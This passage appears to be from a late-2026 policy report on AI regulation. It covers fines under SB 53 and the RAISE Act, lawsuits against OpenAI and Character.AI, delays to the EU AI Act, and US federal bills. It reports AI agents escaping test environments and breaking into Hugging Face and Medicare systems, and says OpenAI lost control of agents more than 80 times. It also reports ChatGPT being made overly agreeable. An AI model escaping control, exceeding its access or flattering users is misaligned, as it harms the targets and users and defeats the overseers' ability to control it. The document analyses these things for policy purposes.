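SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only California's attorney general can seek it. A company can be penalized for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report a critical safety incident, or breaking its own safety framework. In New York, the maximum will also be $1 million for a first violation but $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The bill the legislature passed in 2025 had set both figures ten times higher.

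For scale, Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That averages about $185 million a day, or $128,000 a minute.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Time Anthropic needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation; New York, first violation | $1 million | About 8 minutes |
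| New York, later violation | $3 million | About 23 minutes |
| EU, 3% of a year's revenue at the same rate | About $2 billion | About 11 days |

The maximum applies to each violation, so the total under state law could be higher, but even 20 violations fined at the full $1 million each would cost Anthropic less than three hours' revenue. Obeying the law can cost more than the fine for a single violation. If postponing a new model by one day lost the company just 1% of that day's revenue, the delay would cost $1.8 million, nearly twice the maximum fine for releasing the model in breach of the company's safety framework.

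Fixed fines also lose force as companies grow. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, when California's governor signed SB 53. At that rate, a $1 million fine equaled about an hour and a half of revenue. A year later, it equaled eight minutes. A percentage-based fine grows with the company, so it keeps its effect without an amendment.

Rapid growth complicates the EU's figure as well, because the limit depends on turnover in the preceding financial year. If this means the year before the decision, as it does in competition cases, a fine imposed in December 2026 would depend on Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Four quarters at $1.4 billion would make that $5.6 billion, and the maximum fine would be only about $170 million. If the Commission waited until January 2027, the limit would depend on revenue in 2026 instead. The growth rates Fortune reports imply revenue of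 about $33 billion in the first three quarters of 2026 alone, so the maximum would rise to at least $1 billion.

An actual fine could be far below the maximum. Christoph estimates that 3% of turnover for a company like Alphabet, Google's owner, would exceed €9 billion. July's €890 million fine was therefore less than 0.3% of Alphabet's turnover. The same share of Anthropic's annual revenue, which would be $68 billion at its third-quarter rate, would be about $200 million, or 200 times California's maximum for one violation.

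If California's attorney general proved that a company had misled the public about a catastrophic risk, its business customers might leave and its investors might sue. For a company that markets itself as careful, that threat is probably more serious than a $1 million fine. But someone would have to discover the violation, and SB 53 has no equivalent of Article 92, which lets officials test a model. Illinois's yearly audits should make discovery more likely from 2028.

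SB 53 was of little use to California after the attack on Hugging Face. State officials considered the incident too minor for mandatory reporting, so the attorney general had little basis to seek a penalty for failing to report it. Weak safeguards would have violated SB 53 only if OpenAI's own framework had promised better ones. When California sued OpenAI in November, it alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. That claim fits older, general law better than SB 53's short list of violations.

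## Lawsuits and older laws

California based its suit over the Hugging Face attack on an unfair competition statute and public nuisance law, neither of which was written with AI in mind. General laws like these apply to a developer however much compute it uses, and legislatures don't have to amend them when a new model comes out. The American privacy group EPIC makes the same point in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026): "No law has an AI exemption." But courts usually get involved only after something has gone wrong, and they are slow even then.

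### How old standards keep up

Negligence law requires a company to take reasonable care not to injure others. That standard depends on what a careful company would have known and done at the time, so it rises as knowledge improves. It is much harder now than before July 2026 for a developer to argue that nobody could expect its agents to leave a test and attack another company. The standard of care can change as soon as developers learn of a new danger, while the EU's compute threshold stays at 10^25 until the Commission changes it.

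Product liability law covers injuries from defective products, and the injured person often doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. In many American states, they can show a defect by pointing to a safer design that the maker could reasonably have used.

Consumer protection law forbids deceptive and unfair business practices. An unchanged claim that a chatbot is safe can become deceptive if a new model makes the claim false. Privacy law controls what companies do with personal data, and a federal statute requires online services to get parental consent before collecting data from children under 13.

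### Harm, cause and a claimant

Three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University show how difficult these cases can be. One claimant, a victim's widow, says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss all three suits, arguing that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The widow argues that the First Amendment's free speech protections don't shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

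Cause is easier to prove when an agent breaks into a computer system by itself, because no human criminal comes between the model and the damage. But the victim may still get no compensation, because American negligence law often excludes purely financial loss, which may be all that a company suffers if an agent only reads its files.

Sometimes no suitable party can sue. In November, four non-profits asked a California court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Since 2004, private parties have been able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The developers will probably argue that these groups lost neither. An attorney general doesn't have to meet that condition,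 which is one reason the government cases matter most.

### The government cases

| Case | Legal theory | Remedy sought | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC): OpenAI and Anthropic | Possible unfair or deceptive practices | None yet | Investigation; no public complaint |
| Florida v. OpenAI and Sam Altman, 1 June | Deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, public nuisance, misrepresentation | Damages, penalties, limits on ChatGPT and on new models | In state court; no reported ruling on the injunction |
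| Eight states v. OpenAI, 14 October | State consumer protection laws | Changes to ChatGPT, penalties, damages | Separate cases in eight state courts |
| California v. OpenAI, 16 November | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Court orders, penalties, restitution, surrender of profits | Complaint filed; no reported ruling |

The FTC can act before anyone is hurt, because federal law counts a practice as unfair if it is "likely to cause" substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. The agency has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as Axios first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). In each subpoena, which runs to more than 50 pages, it asks for material on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic,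 Axios Reports* (2026). On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

The request for marketing material suggests that the FTC is considering a deception case, which may be easier to bring than an unfairness case. To prove unfairness, the agency would have to show an injury to consumers, and most known victims of the break-ins were companies and public bodies. The FTC normally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It usually negotiates an order instead, which often lasts 20 years and carries penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation. An order requiring outside experts to inspect a developer's test environments would fill a gap, since no federal AI statute requires such inspections.

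### Florida and eight other states

Florida alleges in a ten-count suit that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit'*. The suit cites the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine after long conversations with the chatbot. The state wants the court to stop OpenAI from presenting ChatGPT as safe and from collecting children's data without parental consent.

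For the first months, the parties disputed which court should hear the case. Breckenridge (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, reported that by mid-July it was before a federal judge and Florida was trying to return it to state court. The judge sent it back in September, according to Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. In the meantime, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

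On 28 September, Florida went much further and sought a temporary injunction to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. In its motion, the state cites the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins and argues that OpenAI's leaders have themselves called for such limits: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." Stan (2026) describes the request in detail in *Stop calling it safe*.

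The eight states that sued in October accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT overly agreeable to win users' trust, and say this leads it to reinforce delusions and give dangerous medical advice. Some also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that all the states but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. The states have reason to expect that such suits can bring large settlements, since Meta had just agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026).

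Courts are well suited to the narrower requests. A judge can decide whether an advertisement was misleading, or order a company to get parental consent. Courts are less suited to the requests about new models, because consumer law has no test for an adequate guardrail or for alignment. METR had inside access to Anthropic's safety case and still wasn't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. A judge in Highlands County, Florida, would have to rely on experts who disagree, so a broad injunction on new models would need technical standards from another source.

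### California v. OpenAI

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous, with safeguards removed, in an environment they could escape from. It rejects the idea that the agents were simply "rogue". It alleges that the company missed or ignored signs of earlier escapes and learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. It also alleges deception, since OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control.

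The investigation has already uncovered incidents that California's reporting rules had not. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state still complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

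OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pointing to other labs would be a weak defence to a negligence claim. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats that lacked working radios, an American appeals court held that an entire industry can fall short of reasonable care. Its claim about safeguards may help OpenAI more when a judge decides what to order, because the company can argue that it has already fixed what the state complains of.

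The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the state has sued two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each loss of control as one violation, the penalty for 80 incidents would be $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2). But it could count misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading communications about pelvic mesh implants, each counted as a separate violation.

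Public nuisance is the less predictable of the two theories. It covers interference with rights the public shares. California courts have used it to make paint companies pay for dealing with lead paint in homes, but Oklahoma's supreme court refused in 2021 to extend it to opioid marketing. If California wins on this theory, the court could order OpenAI to remove the danger, which would probably matter more than any money it had to pay.

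### What the suits did to Character.AI

Character.AI let users talk to chatbots that played fictional characters, friends and romantic partners. The suits against it began before those against OpenAI, so they provide more evidence about whether liability changes what a company does.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, dies by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot |
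| October 2024 | His mother, Megan Garcia, sues, and the company announces new safety measures the same day |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue, and the company announces a separate model for teenagers |
| May 2025 | A federal judge allows most of Garcia's claims to proceed |
| November 2025 | The company ends open-ended chats for under-18s |
| January 2026 | The company and Google, which had licensed its technology, agree to settle with Garcia and other families |
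| 12 October 2026 | The company announces its bankruptcy |
| Early December 2026 | A buyer wins the platform at auction |

In the May 2025 ruling, the judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design and declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. After that, other developers could no longer assume that a court would dismiss such a suit at the start.

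The suits seem to have changed the product. Two of the company's announcements came within days of a suit, although they were also partly a response to press coverage. By late 2025, regulators and legislators were also pressing for stronger protection of minors. But the decisive change, ending teenagers' access to the kind of chat at issue in the Setzer case, came 21 months after Setzer's death and 13 months after his mother sued.

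OpenAI moved faster after Adam Raine's parents sued it in August 2025, introducing parental controls within about five weeks. Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that September that he was "encouraged" by the company's actions. Fourteen months later he sued it over escaped agents. Liability had drawn OpenAI's attention to a harm already in court, but did much less about the harm from escaped agents, which was not yet in court.

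Bankruptcy further weakens the threat of lawsuits. Character.AI had faced suits over the deaths of minors before it declared bankruptcy, according to Futurism's October 2026 report, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, but this doesn't establish that the suits caused the bankruptcy. Bankruptcy normally halts suits against a company, and people with unsecured injury claims share what remains after secured lenders are paid. The winning bid, just over $32 million according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, still needs court approval. A buyer in such a sale can usually acquire the business free of most old claims. The service will continue, without the accounts and data of users under 18.

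The same problem would be far worse after a catastrophe. The non-profits' complaint cites a November filing in which Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophe. A company that can pay for only a fraction of the damage has too little financial reason to prevent the rest, however strict the law is.

### Europe's new product liability law

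The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use online. This settles for the EU the question that OpenAI is disputing in Florida. The directive was adopted in 2024 to replace rules from 1985. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date.

Suppose a companion chatbot launched in 2027 draws a woman into delusions, and a doctor diagnoses her with a psychiatric illness. If she sues, she must prove that the chatbot was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She does not have to prove that the company was careless. Once she has presented a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose evidence such as its test results. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. The court also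 presumes this if the chatbot broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, so a breach of the AI Act could help her win. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she may only have to show that the chatbot was probably defective or that the defect probably caused the harm.

The directive also suits products that change after launch. A company can't escape liability by showing that the product was safe at launch if the defect came from a later update under its control or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for any harm that results.

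The directive has two large gaps. First, only individuals can claim, so a company such as Hugging Face couldn't use it. They can claim only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, and loss of data not used for work at all. Second, under the directive's preamble, information is not a product, so a chatbot company may argue that dangerous advice is just information. Courts will have to decide whether the defect lies in the words or in the software that produced them.

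The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have partly filled the first gap. It would have helped businesses as well as individuals bring fault-based claims by giving them access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, a presumption that the fault caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A company attacked by an AI agent in Europe must therefore rely on national negligence law, which differs from country to country.

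### Data protection acted first

Europe's earliest effective actions against chatbots came from a privacy regulator. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, partly because of risks to children, and it fined the developer €5 million two years later. At the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later with clearer privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and a question about users' age. The authority didn't have to wait for an injured person to sue or prove that anyone had suffered damage. It fined OpenAI €15 million only in December 2024, and OpenAI appealed.

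Ireland's regulator got a similar result from X in 2024. It went to court over the company's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and within about a month X agreed to permanently stop using the disputed data.

In all three cases, the threat of losing access to users or data led to changes within weeks, while the fines took about two years. The changes mostly concerned privacy notices, consent and age checks, because those are what data protection law regulates. Data protection law gives a regulator much less basis to act when a model trained on lawful data learns to break into other people's computers.

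## How the rules are amended, delayed and replaced

Courts can apply a general law to a new kind of harm, but a compute threshold or a list of high-risk uses stays the same until someone amends it. EU legislators have already amended the AI Act once, before its high-risk rules began to apply, and the main effect was to postpone those rules. Members of the US Congress have drafted many bills covering the largest developers, but none has passed.

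### Forty-four months from ChatGPT to enforcement

Legislators added the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations, as Gardhouse and colleagues note.

| Date | Step | Months since ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act | – |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 0 |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts a position with duties for "foundation models" | 6 |
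| December 2023 | Parliament and the member states agree on a chapter for GPAI models | 12 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 20 |
| August 2025 | The duties for GPAI providers begin | 32 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce them | 44 |

Agreeing on the new chapter took about a year, which is quick for a law that needs the support of a parliament and most of 27 governments. France, Germany and Italy were still resisting binding rules for these models in November 2023. The other 32 months followed the political deal, as lawyers finished the text, experts wrote the Code of Practice and the AI Office hired staff. A shorter transition would have saved more time than faster negotiations. The 10^25 compute threshold dates from the December 2023 deal, so it was more than two and a half years old before the Commission could fine anyone for ignoring the duties attached to it.

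### Five ways to update the Act

The table runs from the tools with the least legal force to those with the most.

| Tool | Who decides | Legal force | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | The Commission | Not binding on courts | About 3 months for the GPAI guidelines, from consultation to publication |
| Code of Practice | Independent experts, with the AI Office | Voluntary | About 9 months for the first version |
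| Harmonised standards | European standards bodies | Voluntary, but a company that follows one is presumed to comply | About three and a half years, on the bodies' revised timetable |
| Delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Binding | Drafting, then 3 to 6 months for objections |
| Full amendment | Parliament and the Council | Binding | About 8 months for the Digital Omnibus |

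Binding rules have not always taken longer to produce than voluntary ones. Harmonised standards are voluntary and have taken by far the longest, while the Omnibus, a full amendment, was slightly quicker than the Code. But the Omnibus had two advantages that a stricter law would lack. It mostly gave companies more time, which many of them wanted, and the approaching deadline of 2 August 2026 put pressure on the negotiators. An amendment that imposed new duties would probably take much longer.

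The tools also differ in what they can change. With a delegated act, the Commission can move the compute threshold, revise the criteria for designating systemic-risk models, or add a high-risk use to Annex III. A new use must fall within one of the annex's eight existing areas, so the Commission could add another kind of hiring tool but not an agent that handles a company's confidential deals.

### From "no pause" to a sixteen-month delay

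A harmonised standard turns a vague legal duty into something a company can test. For example, Article 15 of the Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, and a standard can set out how to measure it. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023, while the Act's text was still changing. They were due in April 2025 but missed that deadline by a wide margin.

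The Commission at first refused to move the deadline for companies. In July 2025 its spokesman Thomas Regnier promised "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause", Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*. By early November the standards bodies had announced exceptional measures to speed up their work, including skipping a final vote on some drafts. Two weeks later, Uuk reported that the Commission was expected to propose a one-year delay.

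Christoph explains that the Commission proposed to start the high-risk rules once the standards were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest for the uses in Annex III. Legislators instead set fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which are delays of sixteen and twelve months. Fixed dates are the better choice because companies supply many of the experts who draft the standards, and an open-ended start would have given them a reason not to hurry. If the standards are late again, legislators will have to decide in 2027 whether to postpone the rules once more.

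The amendment nearly failed over a different issue. The centre-right in Parliament, backed by Germany, wanted machinery and medical devices to follow the rules for their own sectors instead of the AI Act, and talks collapsed in the spring of 2026 as a result, according to the Future of Life Institute. Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the EU's rules a "corset" on industrial AI. His Social Democratic coalition partners opposed him in writing to European lawmakers, warning of inconsistent rules and gaps in protection. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June, less than five weeks before the old deadline.

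### Was the delay justified?

If a bank had been required to show in August 2026 that its credit-scoring system was appropriately accurate, it would have had no agreed test to use. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, due that February, existed only as a draft. A large bank could have paid lawyers and engineers to make a good guess, but a small lender might have built the wrong thing and had to start again. Most national authorities were not ready to check the result either.

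The delay also harms people, although they are hard to identify. Someone whom a hiring system wrongly rejects in early 2027 won't have the protection the Act had promised from August 2026. Companies that prepared on time have gained little over competitors that waited, and they may prepare more slowly for the next deadline. Critics also objected to how the EU made the decision. The Future of Life Institute summarises a complaint by 35 organisations and researchers that the Advisory Forum, the Act's formal channel for civil society, did not exist while the Omnibus was being discussed. The Commission had tested its ideas in "Reality Checks" with a small group drawn mainly from industry.

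The case for delay is convincing for duties that need a technical test, such as those on accuracy and robustness, but much weaker for simpler duties. An employer doesn't need a European standard to tell applicants that an AI system is assessing them, or to put a competent person in charge of the system. Legislators could have started the simpler duties soon after the classification guidelines were final and postponed only the rest.

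They could also have used Article 41 of the Act, which allows the Commission to adopt its own "common specifications" when standards are late, instead of waiting for the standards bodies. These specifications would have been rougher than a finished standard, and the Commission may not have had the engineers it needed. But trying them in 2026 would have shown which requirements work in practice, and the standards bodies could have used the results.

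At least the delay left the rules for general-purpose models alone, so the Omnibus did not weaken the Act's main protection against large-scale harm.

### Revision in California and China

California passed SB 53 in about nine months, and the law took effect three months later. Its definitions can change about as quickly. If the state's Department of Technology recommends a lower compute threshold in January 2027 and the legislature agrees that year, the change would normally apply from January 2028. The EU could make the same change faster with a delegated act, but California can make larger changes faster because one legislature and one governor can rewrite the whole statute.

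The safety framework is the most adaptable part of SB 53 and the quickest to revise, but only the developer, which the law is meant to control, can rewrite it.

China publishes a workable version of its tests first and improves it later. Companies could test against the technical document of early 2024 for about 20 months before the national standard took effect, while European companies had nothing comparable to test against. The drawback is that officials can add a category of forbidden speech as easily as a test for cyberattacks, without a vote in any elected parliament.

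### What the experts expected

In a 2024 survey, before any of this happened, Ojanen and colleagues asked 29 European specialists whether the Act's risk-based approach to uses and products would prove future-proof as general-purpose systems became more capable. About a third thought this likely, about a quarter thought it unlikely, and 43% chose the middle of the scale. The specialists also did not agree on whether the AI Office would become a powerful enforcement agency.

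Ojanen and colleagues connect the panel's emphasis on enforcement to a study of European telecoms law by the legal scholar Pablo Ibáñez Colomo, who found that how long a regulation lasts depends mainly on whether legislators stay committed to it. The Omnibus fits that account well. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules because the preparations were late and political priorities had moved towards competitiveness, although no court had found the rules unworkable and no new technology had made them obsolete.

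But the experts seem to have underrated the steps between passing a law and enforcing it. They ranked the standardisation process fifth out of six factors, and late standards then became the main reason for the delay. The scores for the lower factors were very close, though, so their exact order means little. Drafting also mattered, because even a well-funded regulator enforcing the 2021 proposal as written would have had no rules for the developer of a model like GPT-4.

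### Congress and the question of which models to cover

The main American proposals address different faults in the current rules. One fault is that the rules rely on training compute, so they miss smaller models with unusual skills. Senator Mark Warner's July bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) instead covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit high levels of performance" at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The words "could be modified" would usefully cover an open-weight model that becomes dangerous only after someone removes its safeguards. But a developer can't measure performance before training, and the definition sets no threshold for "high" performance.

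The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would have the Commerce Secretary set "capability or other thresholds" by regulation. This approach is probably more durable, because the department could revise the thresholds without going back to Congress. It could use a compute threshold to get early notice of a model, then use test results to decide how to treat it.

That bill would also create a federal duty to report incidents, but what it covers would depend largely on how Congress defines an incident. A separate U.S. House bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), borrows heavily from California. Its definition of catastrophic risk has the same references to murder, assault, extortion and theft, and to a model that evades its developer's control. Its definition of a critical safety incident opens with wording close to California's. If Congress copied California's whole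 definition of an incident, the national reporting duty would not cover the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Access, approval and shutdown

In the autumn of 2026, Warner and two other Democratic senators, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, tried to force a vote on a bill to create an AI safety board in the Commerce Department. Developers would have to share new models with the federal government before releasing them (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*). Warner's July bill, the Secure AI Act, would create a similar board and also require developers to give the government access. At present, a voluntary framework set up by executive order lets developers offer a model for federal cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release.

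King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains, however, that access under the July bill would not let the government block a release or require a company to fix what the tests found. The director of the National Security Agency would only send the company guidance, so the company could lawfully release a model even if testers had found that it could break into hospital networks.

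Other senators wanted stronger powers. In 2025, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed mandatory government testing of AI models before release, according to *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* (Biometric Update). By mid-September 2026, they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

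Both parts of that draft would fill gaps. A duty of care can become stricter without an amendment, as the standard in negligence law does, and a statutory power to block releases could replace improvised measures such as June's export order against Anthropic.

In a letter to the Senate dated 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, asked the government to set binding safety standards in place of the companies' own. They also want mandatory independent audits and closer examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". The mention of internal deployment is the most useful part, because few of the other proposals clearly cover models that the public never sees. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes another Senate measure,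 which would have the FTC enforce disclosure duties. This would help outsiders check companies' promises but wouldn't strengthen the promises themselves.

A shutdown requirement helps at the last stage of a failure, when a developer has noticed the problem and needs to stop the model. It would not help with failures the developer hasn't noticed, such as the Medicare breach. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to build in a way to shut down a model before they started training it, though only for copies under their control. OpenAI's new system for halting jobs suggests that a large company could comply. A good statute would also require regular drills, because a shutdown procedure that staff have never used may not work in an emergency.

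Senator Bernie Sanders made the most far-reaching proposal, a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Under a ban, officials would not have to judge whether such a system is safe, but they would still have to recognise one during development, and tests for dangerous abilities in today's models are already hard to interpret.

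### After the November elections

None of these bills had become law by early December. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of September. On the day AI executives visited the White House, Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson offered "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

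Democrats then won both houses and will take control in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, and the texts may change. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) says strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, so proposals with Republican sponsors probably have the best chance. Those sponsors may ask for limits on state laws in return.

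### Should federal law override the states?

A federal law can override, or preempt, state laws on the same subject. It can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which doesn't. In 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called a ten-year ban "too blunt", according to Biometric Update.

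Later proposals have been narrower. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have blocked state laws on model development for three years but left laws on model use in place, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). California's chatbot law would probably have survived, while SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois would have been the main targets. A three-year ban starting in January 2027 would have covered the first two annual audits in Illinois.

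The two representatives revised their plan and presented it in July as the FRONTIER Act. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, praised its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. Purser had criticised the first draft, which makes the praise more informative, although the sponsors' allies had a reason to quote supporters. The September Senate draft would also override state laws, in exchange for the duty of care and the blocking power.

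Supporters of preemption have a reasonable argument. A model trained in California is available in every state, and a federal agency can hire specialists and see classified intelligence that a state office can't. States have also had trouble passing strong laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that existing frameworks largely share the same basic methods, such as published safety plans and risk assessments, but differ in whom and what they cover, which a single federal definition could settle.

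The strongest argument against preemption is that states act faster than Congress. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws for frontier developers while Congress has passed none, and California can revise its law within about a year. A federal ceiling would leave Congress as the only legislature able to correct a mistake. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies therefore want a federal floor that states can build on. Senator Schatz has separately introduced a bill to repeal Trump's executive order against state AI laws, with five other Democratic senators as cosponsors (Office of Senator Schatz, *Schatz, Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Repeal Trump's AI Moratorium*).

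A federal floor is safer than a ceiling while the federal rules are untested. If Republicans will vote for the law only with a ceiling, the ceiling should apply only to duties that the federal law actually replaces, and it should expire. Giving up Illinois's audits might be worthwhile for a federal law with binding standards, inspections and a power to block releases, but it would not be for one that only required disclosure.

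### Extending the AI Act to agents and unreleased models

The EU could mend some gaps in its Act within months, but others need a new amendment.

| Gap | Quickest tool | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The GPAI test leaves out biology models | Guidelines | A court may read the Act differently |
| The compute threshold is out of date | Delegated act | Parliament or the Council can object |
| Developers need not report near misses | Revised Code of Practice | It is voluntary, and Meta hasn't signed |
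| Agents cause harm outside the eight high-risk areas | Full amendment | No proposal yet |
| Developers use powerful models that they never release | Full amendment | Companies can keep the models outside the EU |

Adding agents to the list of high-risk systems would probably be the wrong amendment, though it would be the simplest. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that rules built around a single model or system are likely to miss risks that arise only once an agent is running, and that regulators who check periodically lack the tools to intervene. A better amendment would attach duties to what an agent can do. Any company that lets an agent spend money, delete files or log in to other people's systems could be required to limit those permissions, record how the agent uses them and be able to withdraw them immediately. A recipe assistant with none of these permissions would remain exempt, however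 capable its model.

Legislators could settle much of the dispute over whether the Act covers unreleased models with a few words in Article 2. The Act already covers a provider that puts a *system* into service for its own use in the EU, and the same wording could apply to systemic-risk models. Legislators would also need to limit the testing exemption so that it no longer covered dangerous models connected to outside networks. Applying both changes only to systemic-risk models would protect university research. It would still be up to California or Congress to regulate work that American developers keep outside the EU.

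The Act as passed in 2024 requires the Commission to assess by August 2028 whether Annex III needs new areas. If the Commission proposed an amendment then and the EU took as long as it did over the original Act, the change would enter into force in late 2031. If the EU moved as fast as it did on the Omnibus, the change would be ready in 2029. Supporters of rules for agents may do better to attach them to a bill already before Parliament, as happened with the "nudification" ban, than to wait for the formal review.

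### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Governments have not yet agreed a text. A parliamentary committee had called for a British AI bill in September, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

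The G20 is a sensible forum because it includes the United States, China and the EU. But it works by consensus and can't bind its members, so the compact will probably be no stronger than its most reluctant signatory will accept. When Ojanen and colleagues surveyed experts in 2024, 86% thought robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade was desirable, but only about a quarter thought it likely.

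Neither European nor Californian law required OpenAI to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach. No national law can close this gap alone, but a modest agreement between governments could. Each government could name a contact point that is open day and night, and agree to pass on within 24 hours any report of an AI agent entering systems in another country. They could do this without first agreeing on what counts as a frontier model, and Britain could test the arrangement with a few willing countries before the G20 meets.
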